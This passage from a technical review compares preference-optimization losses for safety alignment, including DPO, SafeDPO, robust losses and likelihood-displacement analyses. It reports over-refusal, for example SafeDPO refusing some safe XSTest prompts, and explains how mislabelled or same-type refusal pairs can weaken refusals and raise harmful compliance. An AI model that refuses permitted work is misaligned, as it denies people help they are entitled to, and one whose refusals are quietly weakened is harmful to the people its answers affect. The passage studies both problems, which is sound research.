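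| Mistral 7B | 3.8% | 0.9% | 41.5% | 54.7% |

The gains on the two Llama 3 models are small because DPO had already stopped nearly all the attacks. On Llama 2 and Mistral, most of the improvement comes from prompts in other languages, where attack success fell from 26.4% to 4.1% for Llama 2 and from 13.4% to 1.7% for Mistral. On unmodified prompts, Llama 2 did slightly worse than with DPO. The MMLU gain for Mistral may not be real, since the paper reports the same DPO score and standard deviation for Mistral as for Llama 2, which looks like a copying error.

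### Whether the offset buys safety with over-refusal

The clearest evidence of a drawback comes from SafeDPO's developers. On XSTest, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, a model trained with SafeDPO gave no harmful answers but fully or partly refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts.

| Training | Over-refusal | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, more helpful answer chosen | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, less harmful answer chosen | 4.0% | 81.5% |
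| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues accept that strict safety comes "at the cost of conservativeness". They attribute the extra refusals to the strict constraint, which makes the model cautious when a harmless prompt resembles a harmful one. Safe RLHF limits harm only on average, which allows more borderline answers.

This explanation is incomplete. A helpful answer to "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty" is safe, so the constraint allows it. The model refuses because it has generalized too broadly from its training pairs. The offset could contribute, because a pair that teaches the model to answer a harmless question instead of refusing has two safe answers and so gets no offset, while the pairs that teach refusal keep almost their full weight. But the XSTest comparison includes SafeDPO only with D = 10. A run with D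 = 0 would show how much of the over-refusal comes from the offset and how much from the reordering.

It is unclear whether the other methods cause over-refusal. Nguyen and colleagues mention it as a possible side effect of BSO and interpret the decline at high penalties as excessive caution, but their average helpfulness scores cannot isolate over-refusal. MMLU does not measure it either, because its questions rarely resemble harmful requests.

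### What a wrong safety label does

All of these methods rely more heavily on the safety labels than DPO does on its preference labels. Suppose an annotator wrongly marks a helpful answer to a harmless question as unsafe, and the other answer in the pair is a needless refusal. SafeDPO will make the refusal the chosen answer and, with D = 10, train towards it at nearly full weight even after the margin has passed 4. Under DPO, a pair in the same wrong order would have lost most of its weight by then. Mislabelling an unsafe answer as safe is also harmful. If the other answer is unsafe too, SafeDPO makes the mislabelled one the chosen answer in a decisive pair instead of dropping the pair.

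Random errors are less of a problem. If 10% of decisive pairs have their safety labels reversed, the average push in the right direction is

0.9 σ(D − m) − 0.1 σ(D + m).

With D = 10, this stays positive until the margin reaches about 12.1, compared with 2.2 for DPO, so the offset helps the correct majority outweigh the errors if the model treats similar pairs alike. But if annotators repeatedly make the same mistake on borderline requests, the model will learn that mistake as a rule, and the offset will strengthen it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BSO inherits errors and biases from its labels. Its preferred weight would amplify them further because it has no upper limit.

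## The view that hard pairs should count for less

DPO gives its largest weights to pairs that training has moved the wrong way. This is useful if the labels are right and the model still has something to learn, but harmful if the labels are wrong. Several research teams think wrong labels are common enough that a loss should give such pairs less weight. Most of their experiments support this view when the label errors are random, but few measure refusals.

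### What one reversed refusal pair costs

Suppose a dataset contains a request for help with a burglary and marks the instructions as chosen and the refusal as rejected. Other pairs in the data are labeled correctly and teach the model to refuse. As they reach a margin of m, the reversed pair falls to about −m, and the ratio between its weight and theirs is

σ(m) / σ(−m) = eᵐ.

At m = 4, one reversed pair offsets about 55 correct ones. It pushes towards compliance at nearly full weight, and that weight falls only once the model has moved towards complying. If the model treats all these pairs alike, reversing 1% of them keeps the average margin from rising above log 99, or about 4.6. The sigmoid loss gives the reversed pair and the correct pairs the same small weight, so the net push is always in the direction of the correct majority.

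Many pairs in public safety data do not teach refusal cleanly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports the shares of chosen answers that are unsafe and rejected answers that are safe in PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. These shares imply that at most about 14,000 of the 92,840 pairs have a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. In the rest, both answers are safe, both are unsafe, or only the rejected answer is safe. The reversed pairs in HH-RLHF are systematic, because its labels reward helpfulness and a compliant answer often looks more helpful. Most experiments on noisy preferences instead swap the answers in randomly chosen pairs, which is an easier problem.

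### Why a symmetric loss tolerates uneven errors

Nishimori and colleagues, who proposed SymPO, show why errors that favor one side act like random flips. Let *a* be the share of pairs in which the first answer is truly better. Annotators mislabel a pair with probability e₁ when the first answer is better and e₂ when the second is.

1. Exchange the two answers in a random half of the pairs, and reverse the labels of those pairs. The margin changes sign along with the label, so the loss stays the same.
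2. The first answer is now better in exactly half of the pairs.
3. Both positions now contain the same mixture of errors, so the error rate is ae₁ + (1 − a)e₂ whichever answer is better.

For example, an annotator might always prefer GPT-4's answer, which is actually better 80% of the time. All the errors are on the other 20% of pairs, but they affect the expected loss in the same way as flipping 20% of labels at random. A symmetric loss then has the same best solution as with clean labels, as long as the average error rate is below one half.

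This argument is weaker for refusals. An annotator who always prefers the compliant answer might mislabel only 20% of the pairs in a dataset but every pair with a harmful prompt. A language model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it can learn to comply with the harmful ones under any of these losses.

Their theorem guarantees the ranking of answers. With unlimited data, the best solution under a symmetric loss orders any two answers as the true preferences do, and this is enough to make the trained policy better on average than the reference model. It does not recover how strong the preferences are. If a share q of people prefer the refusal, the expected sigmoid loss is

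q + (1 − 2q) σ(m).

Whenever q is above one half, the expected sigmoid loss keeps falling as m grows, so the best margin is infinite whether 51% or 99% of people prefer the refusal. Under DPO, the best margins are 0.04 and 4.6, respectively. The difference hardly matters for a plainly harmful request, but on a borderline request that divides annotators, the sigmoid loss pushes the model toward the majority's preference. If a narrow majority prefers refusing, this could add to over-refusal.

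### How SymPO, ROPO and Dr. DPO perform

Nishimori and colleagues trained a small network to tell which of two handwritten digits was larger. With 40% of the labels flipped, the network reached 68.8% accuracy using the sigmoid loss and 58.3% using the DPO-style logistic loss. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 pairs each from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini rated the model's answer more helpful than a reference answer.

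| Loss | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO (loss only) | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss scores 2.5 and 5.2 points higher than DPO, but about half of that lead is present without added flips. Some of that half may come from errors already in the datasets, and some may have nothing to do with noise. rDPO did no better than DPO even though the team gave it the true noise rate. All these scores measure helpfulness, so they don't show whether the models refuse harmful requests.

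ROPO (robust preference optimization) combines the DPO and sigmoid losses, so badly ranked pairs still get some weight. The full method also filters out suspect pairs and uses rejection sampling, but Nishimori and colleagues tested only the loss.

Dr. DPO ("distributionally robustifying" DPO) compares each pair with the others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give its loss, which in terms of p = σ(m) is

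L = −b log(average of p^(1/b)).

The average covers all the training pairs, or in practice those in a batch. A smaller constant b shifts more weight to pairs that already have a high p. With b = 1, each pair's gradient weight is the sigmoid loss's weight, p(1 − p), divided by the average p, which is the same for every pair in the batch. At the start of training the average p is 1/2, so the division doubles the sigmoid weight from 0.25 to DPO's 0.5. Results for Dr. DPO with b = 1 are therefore also evidence about the sigmoid loss.

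### FocalPO's test of easy against hard pairs

Liu and colleagues tested FocalPO without adding any flipped labels. They trained Llama 3 8B and compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general instructions. After a correction for answer length, FocalPO won 54.7% of comparisons, SimPO 53.7% and DPO 48.2%. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 22.5%, 21.5% and 20.6%.

They also tried the reverse, multiplying the DPO loss by 1 − p to emphasize badly ranked pairs, and this did worse than DPO. They conclude that training should focus on pairs the model can already rank correctly. But the result also fits the view that DPO's weights already fade too early, because the change mainly makes the weights of well-ranked pairs fade sooner. At m = 4 it cuts the weight from 0.018 to 0.0006, while at m = −4 it raises the weight only from 0.98 to 1.04.

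### Methods that estimate which labels to trust

A fixed curve treats all pairs with the same margin alike, but some newer methods use more information. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPO-PRO, which starts from an estimate q of the probability that one answer beats the other, such as the share of annotators who prefer it. The method allows for an error in q of up to √(ρq(1 − q)), where ρ sets the degree of caution, and trains on whichever value in that range gives the largest loss.

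The method mainly weakens training on pairs that divide annotators. If 80% prefer a refusal and ρ = 0.1, the best margin falls from 1.39 to about 0.72. At the same ρ, the best margin is zero if the majority is smaller than about 65%. With a single yes-or-no label per pair, q is 0 or 1, so the permitted error is zero and the method reduces to ordinary DPO. Most refusal datasets would therefore need extra annotations or a judge model's scores.

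The results are mixed. Kim, Verma and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback and used a reward model to compare its answers with the dataset's chosen answers.

| Method | No noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

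The paper says that DPO-PRO leads at every noise level on this measure, but it is behind at 30% noise. At 60%, most labels are wrong, so the more cautious setting probably wins because it learns less from them. In a second task, designing reward functions for a public health program, DPO-PRO scored 63.9% with 30% noise, against 45.0% for DPO. Without noise, it scored 35.3%, against 55.0% for DPO. Noise should not raise a method's score by almost 29 points, which suggests that these results vary a lot between runs.

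Qu and colleagues train a small network that takes a pair's margin and the combined growth of its two answers and gives the pair a weight between 0 and 1. After each trial update, the method translates some prompts into Chinese and back, then checks whether the model still ranks the answers the same way. It adjusts the network to make these rankings more consistent, so it needs no clean labels.

They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with random flips and had GPT-5.1 compare its answers with those of a DPO model trained on the same data. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won. Many were ties, so a method can lead with a share below 50%.

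| Method | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 18.6% | 14.4% | 13.1% |
| rDPO | 44.5% | 49.9% | 41.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.5% | 60.6% | 39.9% |
| Fixed weight σ(m) | 62.6% | 63.9% | 37.5% |
| Learned weight | 65.1% | 74.0% | 40.6% |

cDPO lost more comparisons to DPO than it won at every noise rate, as one might expect from a method that smooths labels that noise has already smoothed. The fixed-weight version multiplies DPO's weight 1 − p by p, which again gives the sigmoid loss's update. Its results are close to Dr. DPO's here and almost identical on a second task, summarizing Reddit posts. A simple bell-shaped weight thus provides most of the benefit, and the learned network adds a clear gain in only some settings.

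PORT, a method from Zhu and colleagues, weights tokens individually. It ranks the probabilities of all tokens in a batch, then compares the rejected and chosen tokens at each position. If the rejected token ranks much higher, PORT treats the position as suspect and gives it less weight. This position-by-position comparison works better for answers of similar length than for a short refusal paired with a long harmful answer.

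They trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and measured the share of safe answers to a separate set of prompts. With 30% of labels flipped, this safety rate was 42% for DPO, 48% for cDPO, 49% for rDPO, 50% for Dr. DPO and 55% for PORT. As the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%, DPO's rate fell from 45% to 38% and PORT's from 56% to 53%. When the 40% of labels that were flipped were mostly on pairs whose two responses were similar in quality, which is more realistic, PORT's rate was 49% instead of 53% and Dr. DPO's was 44% instead of 48%.

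At the settings Zhu and colleagues chose, PORT's token weights range from about 1.1 to 2.0, while DPO's are always 1. PORT therefore raises every token's contribution to the margin above its level in DPO, including those of suspect tokens, which it raises less. This has much the same effect as a higher β. A comparison with DPO at a higher β would show how much of PORT's gain comes from this effect.

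Their theory also suggests when reducing the weight of suspect pairs is worthwhile. With random flips at rate ε, they can guarantee a less biased gradient only once the average DPO weight has fallen below ε. Training cannot start in this condition, because every weight is then 1/2 and cutting weights would remove more correct signal than noise. With 10% flips, the average weight falls to ε when the typical margin reaches about 2.2. Image classifiers trained on noisy labels need a similar warm-up period.

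### Tests on safety data

*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for refusal training. They trained several models on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with β = 0.1 and the same learning rate for every loss, and measured attack success with a judge model. These results use the dataset's original labels, without added flips.

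| Loss | Llama 3 8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 3 8B, HarmBench | Qwen2.5 7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.6% | 41.0% | 20.6% | 32.5% |
| IPO | 26.8% | 33.5% | 21.3% | 30.5% |
| cDPO | 37.9% | 61.0% | 31.8% | 45.5% |
| rDPO | 6.6% | 6.0% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Dr. DPO's results strongly support giving hard pairs less weight, since attack success on HarmBench fell from 41% to 2% on Llama 3. But rDPO did almost as well, and it gives hard pairs slightly more weight than DPO does. The weights of cDPO, DPO and rDPO differ only by a constant, which is negative for cDPO, zero for DPO and positive for rDPO. Safety improves in the same order on both models, which fits the view that DPO's weights fade too early. Reducing the weight of hard pairs therefore seems to be only one of the ways to get a safer model from this dataset.

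These experiments include no test of over-refusal, so some of the improvement could be indiscriminate refusal.

Yang, Tao and colleagues also propose their own method, ShaPO, which aims to keep a model safe when its parameters change slightly. It finds the roughly 1% of neurons most closely tied to safety, shifts them slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, and computes the update from there. On Llama 3, adding a version of ShaPO to ordinary DPO hardly helped. Attack success rose from 26.6% to 27.3% on PKU-SafeRLHF and fell from 28.8% to 26.3% on average across four other benchmarks. The best results on this model came from combining ShaPO with Dr. DPO and an external reward model, which lowered attack success on PKU-SafeRLHF to 1.1%. Dr. DPO alone had already lowered it to 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from changing the loss.

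They then flipped 10%, 20% and 40% of the training labels for two smaller models. DPO's win rate fell sharply. The more robust losses had smaller drops in win rate, though these were still noticeable at the highest noise level. The version of ShaPO with a reward model held up best. Its reward model was trained on the original PKU-SafeRLHF data, so it gave the method information unaffected by the flips.

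*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* keeps the hard pairs and trains on them last. To measure difficulty, the method has the untrained model answer each prompt and compares the meaning of its answer with the safe and unsafe answers in the pair. A pair is harder when the model's answer is closer to the unsafe one. Within each of three stages, the pool of available pairs grows from easy to hard, quickly at first and then more slowly. With 25% less data, the method matched the safety of ordinary DPO.

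The dataset no longer contained reversed pairs, so its hard pairs were mostly difficult for other reasons. The models still became safer than under DPO, which suggests that hard pairs do little harm when they are labeled correctly, although the experiment doesn't show that hard pairs are necessary.

### What a model loses by ignoring hard pairs

Some hard pairs contain the requests that a safe model most needs to recognize. A user might hide a request for a poison recipe in a story or a cipher, or ask about a rare harm that few training prompts cover. Pairs that teach the model to help with harmless fiction could push the disguised request's margin down to −4. At that margin, DPO gives the pair nearly full weight, while the sigmoid loss gives it almost none.

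If the margin changes in proportion to the weight, the sigmoid loss takes about 13 times as long as DPO, at the same learning rate, to bring a pair's margin from −4 back to zero. From −8 it takes over 300 times as long, so in practice the pair never recovers. MAE fails on 100-class images for the same reason.

Average scores can hide this loss. If 2% of harmful prompts are disguised and the model fails on all of them, its overall refusal rate falls by only two points, but an attacker who discovers the disguise can use it every time.

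The strongest evidence that hard pairs can do harm even when correctly labelled comes from general preference data. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained six models on random halves of a dataset and measured each pair's DPO loss under the models that had not trained on it. Largely the same pairs were hard for different models. Four models gave better chat answers when trained on only the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback, or the easiest 60% of a smaller and cleaner dataset, than when trained on the full dataset.

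To test whether wrong labels were responsible, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in the smaller dataset. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, and they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. The result makes it unlikely that most hard pairs are mislabeled, but a large minority could be. If 30% of them had wrong labels, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong, and performance could still drop.

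Their comparison of model sizes is more convincing. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Whether a label is wrong doesn't depend on the size of the model, so at least some of the hard pairs seem to contain distinctions that only the larger model could learn. For refusal training, this suggests that the right amount of down-weighting depends on the model, and that a curve tuned on a small model could discard pairs that would help a larger one. Gao and colleagues did not test safety data, where dropping those pairs could do more harm.

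### Telling wrong labels from difficult requests

Current signals only partly separate mislabeled pairs from hard pairs with correct labels. Zhu and colleagues split 128 pairs from HH-RLHF by how clearly the untrained model favored the chosen answer. A separate reward model agreed with the label on 83% of the clear pairs but only 59% of the unclear ones. Wrong labels are therefore probably more common among unclear pairs, but many unclear pairs are still labeled correctly. The weights learned by Qu and colleagues' network overlap in a similar way. On HH-RLHF with 20% of labels flipped, correct pairs had an average weight of 0.54 and flipped pairs 0.39. With 40% flipped, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50.

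A pair can also be hard because neither answer is clearly better. *PLC-DPO* (2026) separates such pairs from those with reversed labels, because a reversed label needs correcting but a pair without a clear preference should not push the model in either direction. Many pairs of refusals probably have no clear preference, and a loss that depends only on the margin cannot distinguish them from pairs that are hard because the prompt disguises a harmful request.

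Decisive pairs allow a more direct check, because a person or a judge model can usually read an answer and label whether it refuses. SafeDPO uses such labels to put reversed pairs in the right order, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* uses them to remove those pairs. Both leave the remaining hard pairs at full weight. Reducing the weight of hard pairs makes more sense when reading the answers does not settle which is better, as when both comply and one is slightly less harmful.

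## The view that the direction of the update is at fault

Giving hard pairs less weight changes how far each pair moves the model, but not in which direction. Razin and colleagues argue that the direction itself is wrong for some pairs, because each step that widens the margin also makes the chosen refusal less likely. Some of the lost probability can go to answers that comply, which is the harmful form of likelihood displacement. Two other teams give other explanations for the refusal's drop in probability, and the explanations differ on which answers become more likely.

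### Why separate scores cannot cause the problem

Suppose a model must answer a harmful request with one token: No, Never or Yes. It gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A same-type pair has No as the preferred response and Never as the rejected one.

Suppose also that training can move each token's score independently. The gradient of log p(No) with respect to the scores is 1 for No's own score, minus each token's probability. The gradient of log p(Never) has the same form, with the 1 on Never's score. DPO subtracts one from the other, so the probabilities cancel. A step of size a then raises No's score by a, lowers Never's by a and leaves Yes's score alone. For a small step, the log-probability of the chosen token changes by

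a (1 − p(c) + p(r)),

which is never negative. With a = 0.2, the probabilities become about 0.66 for No, 0.07 for Never and 0.27 for Yes, as one would hope.

Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token cannot lose probability in this way if the model's internal summary of the prompt stays fixed and only the final layer trains. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, reach the same conclusion for a model that initially spreads its probability evenly over a set of tokens. For one-token answers, then, displacement requires several tokens to share features, so that training cannot change one token's score without changing others.

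### How preferring No to Never can teach Yes

Real models have such features. Before choosing each token, a model condenses the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector of the same length. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of its vector with h, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Changing h therefore changes all the scores at once.

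Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. The token vectors are No (−1, 1), Never (−2, 1) and Yes (1, 1). The first coordinate runs from refusal to agreement, so Never is a stronger refusal than No. The update changes only the hidden state. Each token's score also includes a fixed constant, which makes the starting probabilities 0.6 for No, 0.1 for Never and 0.3 for Yes.

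The direction that most quickly widens the gap between No and Never is the difference between their vectors:

(−1, 1) − (−2, 1) = (1, 0).

A step of 0.2 in this direction changes the scores by −0.2 for No, −0.4 for Never and +0.2 for Yes. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its change gives 0.491, 0.067 and 0.366. Dividing these by their sum, 0.925, gives the new probabilities.

If No is instead preferred to Yes, the pair is decisive, and the direction is (−1, 1) − (1, 1) = (−2, 0). The last column shows a step of 0.2 in this direction.

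| Token | Start | No preferred to Never | No preferred to Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Never | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Training the model to prefer No to Never works as intended, raising the odds of No over Never from 6 to 7.3. But the subtraction removes what the two refusals share and leaves only their difference in emphasis. Moving away from the more emphatic refusal also moves the model towards agreement. With the decisive pair, the difference is refusal itself, so both refusals gain, including the one that isn't in the pair.

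The vectors are invented, but Razin and colleagues saw the same effect in real models, where training to prefer No to Never often sharply raised the probability of Yes.

### Why a positive weight cannot help a single pair

The gradient weight multiplies the whole step. The sigmoid loss starts with half of DPO's weight, so it moves the hidden state by 0.1 instead of 0.2. The probabilities are then 0.57, 0.09 and 0.35, and a second step takes them to the values DPO reached in one. When the model trains on this pair alone, every loss that keeps DPO's direction moves it along the same path, as long as the steps are small and the weight is positive, but the losses differ in how fast they move it and where they stop.

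The losses weaken or stop their updates too late to prevent the damage. Once the log-probability gap has grown by 1, the model answers Yes 78% of the time. With β = 0.1, the margin is only 0.1 at that point, so DPO's gradient weight has barely fallen. IPO with τ = 0.1 stops when the gap has grown by 5, and by then the model answers Yes over 99.9% of the time. A small margin therefore doesn't mean that the model is still close to where it started.

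With many pairs, weights do affect the direction of the overall update, because they determine how much each pair contributes to the sum. Giving more weight to "No over Yes" and less to "No over Never" would make this model safer. But a weight that depends only on the margin starts out equal for both pairs.

### The theorems for one-token answers

Razin and colleagues generalize the example to a model in which both the token vectors and the hidden states can change during training. Their theorems simplify by assuming that training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size approaches zero, and that each hidden state can be trained as a separate parameter. A real network computes all its hidden states from shared weights.

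Write v(z) for the vector of token z. For training on a single pair, their first theorem gives the rate of change of log p(c) as a positive factor, which contains the gradient weight, times

A − (1 − p(c) + p(r)) v(c)·v(r) − Σ p(z) v(z)·(v(c) − v(r)),

where the sum runs over all tokens outside the pair. The terms have these meanings:

- A is never negative. It equals (1 − p(c))‖v(c)‖² + p(r)‖v(r)‖² + (1 − p(c) + p(r))‖h‖².
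- The product v(c)·v(r) measures how similar the two tokens' vectors are. The more similar they are, the more the push against the rejected token also lowers the chosen one.
- The sum is large when tokens that are already likely have vectors pointing in the direction of the update. These tokens take probability from the chosen one.

For No and Never, the expression is (1.3 + 0.5‖h‖²) − 1.5 − 0.3, or 0.5‖h‖² − 0.5. The 0.5‖h‖² term comes from training the token vectors and has the same helpful effect as when scores move separately. The example fixes those vectors, which leaves only −0.5, so No loses probability. If the vectors could move too, No would still lose probability whenever ‖h‖² was below 1. The outcome depends on whether training mainly changes the token vectors or the hidden state, and the example shows only the less favorable case.

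A second theorem covers the tokens outside the pair. The log-probability of such a token z changes at a rate proportional to

v(z)·(v(c) − v(r)) + k,

where k is the same for all of them. The tokens whose vectors align best with the update therefore gain most. Razin and colleagues split the vector v(c) − v(r) into a part along v(c) and a part at right angles to it. The second part was larger for every model and token pair they measured. Since the directions of token vectors often encode meaning, this would explain how probability can go to tokens whose meaning is unrelated or even opposite to the chosen one.

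The bracketed factors do not depend on the loss function. Razin and colleagues state the theorems for convex losses, including DPO and IPO, but the same derivation also works for the sigmoid loss because its weight is positive.

### From the theorem to the CHES score

A whole answer has a hidden state for each token, and each one depends on the tokens before it. If the two answers start with different tokens, and we assume the hidden states are freely trainable, the answers share only the token vectors and the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The shared hidden state gives the same terms as before for the first tokens, and the shared token vectors add new ones.

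Let hᵢ be the hidden state from which the model predicts the i-th token of the chosen answer, and h′ⱼ the one for the j-th token of the rejected answer. The new contribution to the rate of change of log π(c | x) is

Σᵢ Σₖ αᵢₖ hᵢ·hₖ − Σᵢ Σⱼ α′ᵢⱼ hᵢ·h′ⱼ.

The first double sum compares the chosen answer with itself, and the second compares it with the rejected answer. Each coefficient α is the dot product of two prediction errors and always lies between −2 and 2. A prediction error is a vector with 1 for the actual token and 0 for every other token, minus the vector of the model's probabilities for all tokens.

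Suppose the model gives "help" and "assist" equal probability at one position in each answer. If both answers use "help" there, the coefficient is 0.5, and lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers the probability of "help" in the chosen one. If the rejected answer uses "assist" instead, the coefficient is −0.5, and the same update raises the probability of "help" in the chosen answer. If the model already gives either token a probability near 1, the coefficient is close to zero.

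Across three models and two general preference datasets, over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average. Razin and colleagues therefore set them all to 1, which turns the double sums into products of two totals. Let H be the sum of the chosen answer's hidden states and H′ the sum of the rejected answer's. Reversing the sign, so that a higher score means more displacement, gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

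CHES = H·H′ − ‖H‖².

H·H′ estimates how much of the push against the rejected answer carries over to the chosen one, and ‖H‖² estimates how strongly the push for the chosen answer raises its own probability. Suppose the chosen answer is a refusal with H = (2, 1). If the rejected answer is also a refusal, with H′ = (3, 1), the score H·H′ − ‖H‖² is 7 − 5 = 2. If the rejected answer complies and has H′ = (−1, 2), the score is 0 − 5 = −5.

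Replacing every coefficient with 1 is crude, since nearly a third of them were not positive. The main support for it comes from tests on general preference data, where the chosen answers lost more probability in subsets with higher CHES scores. The edit distance between the two answers did not predict the loss.

Length is a bigger problem for refusals. In current models, almost all pairs of hidden states have a positive dot product (over 99% for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback), so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to H·H′. For example, a 20-token refusal might be paired with a 400-token harmful answer. If the dot products are 1 within the refusal and 0.2 between the two answers, the score is 20 × 400 × 0.2 − 20 × 20 = 1,200, which marks a clearly decisive pair as risky.

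Razin and colleagues filter refusal data with a length-normalized version of the score, which replaces the totals H and H′ with averages over tokens. The same pair then scores 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The normalized score matches intuition better, but the theorem leads to the version with totals. A possible explanation is that many tokens in a long answer are easy to predict from the preceding ones, so their true coefficients are close to zero and setting them to 1 exaggerates the effect of length.

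### How pairs for other prompts interfere

A refusal can also lose probability because of pairs for other prompts. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues show that the effect of another pair, with chosen token c′ and rejected token r′, depends on how similar the two prompts' hidden states are, multiplied by

[1 if c = c′] − [1 if c = r′] + p(r′) − p(c′),

where the probabilities are the model's for the original prompt.

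Suppose "Sorry" is the chosen token for a harmful prompt and has probability 0.6, while "Sure" has 0.3. A pair for a harmless prompt rejects "Sorry" in favor of "Sure". The expression equals −1 + 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.7, so training on the harmless pair makes the model less likely to refuse the harmful prompt if the two prompts' hidden states have a positive dot product. The dot product was positive for every pair of prompts that Razin and colleagues checked in one dataset. A dataset like the one for Apertus, where about nine in ten pairs favor answering over refusing, could therefore weaken refusals even if every label is right. A good model would give harmful and harmless prompts very different hidden states, which would limit the effect.

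Interference is possible without any shared tokens. If neither token in the other pair is "Sorry", the expression is p(r′) − p(c′), which is negative whenever the model already gives c′ a higher probability than r′ for the harmful prompt.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, focus on the downward push against the rejected answer. Lowering log p(r) by gradient descent changes the scores as well as the probabilities of other tokens. A step of size a lowers r's score by a(1 − p(r)) and raises the score of every other token j by a × p(j). Likely tokens thus get the largest increase. To a first approximation, token j gains probability only if

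p(j) + p(r) > Σ p(i)²,

where the sum runs over all tokens. The most likely token other than r always gains. When the model is confident and r is unlikely, the right-hand side is large and p(r) is tiny, so nearly every other token loses.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.80 for Yes, 0.15 for No, 0.04 for Perhaps and 0.01 for Never. A step of size 1 that only pushes down Never changes them to about 0.89, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.002. Never started at only 0.01, so most of the 0.09 that Yes gains comes from the other answers, mainly No. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It should be strongest when the rejected answers come from people or other models, because the model in training usually assigns such answers low probability. Answers that the model sampled itself are less affected.

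They tested the idea on six small models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs each from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and their paraphrases all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they fed the model each chosen answer piece by piece and recorded the probability of the most likely next token at each step. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. This shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated, but not whether they became harmful, because the tokens do not form an answer that the model would write. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reports the same pattern and presents a method that weakens the push on rejected answers that are already improbable.

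Ren and Sutherland also tried to reduce the effect by first making the rejected answers more probable. They ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, then ordinary DPO. Before DPO, the model was slightly worse than the baseline, but after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers in 69% of comparisons and Claude in 60%. This supports their explanation, but the method is unattractive for refusals because it would first train the model to write the harmful answers.

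Squeezing cannot be the whole explanation. Ren and Sutherland prove the effect for one-token answers with a fixed hidden state, but Razin and colleagues object that the chosen answer never loses probability in that setting. The upward push on the chosen token cancels the harmful part of the downward push on the rejected one. In the four-token example, a step of size 1 on the preference for No over Never raises the probability of No from 0.15 to 0.33 and lowers that of Yes from 0.80 to 0.64.

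The objection is weaker for long answers. Once the two answers have diverged, the model predicts their next tokens from different contexts, so the upward push no longer cancels the downward push at the same position. After a harmful answer begins with "Sure, first find out", lowering the probability of its next word could raise the probability of a more likely harmful continuation. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that squeezing becomes more complicated in full answers and leave a detailed analysis to later work.

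*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, also traces the problem to the rejected half of the update. It finds that when the rejected answer is already easy to reject, DPO's weight shrinks, but often not enough to keep that half from being disproportionately large and noisy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method, and derives a score for spotting harmful tokens before an update.

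Removing the downward push altogether could make the model generalize less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two halves of DPO and finds that the downward half has no clear effect on outputs for familiar kinds of prompts, but affects outputs for unfamiliar ones later in training. It suggests that this half may help DPO generalize better than SFT. For refusals, that could matter most on new kinds of attack.

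### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues give a condition that applies to any model, without assumptions about its hidden states. Let a = ∇log π(c | x) and b = ∇log π(r | x), and let C be the learning rate times β times the gradient weight. After one small DPO step,

change in log π(c | x) ≈ C (‖a‖² − a·b),

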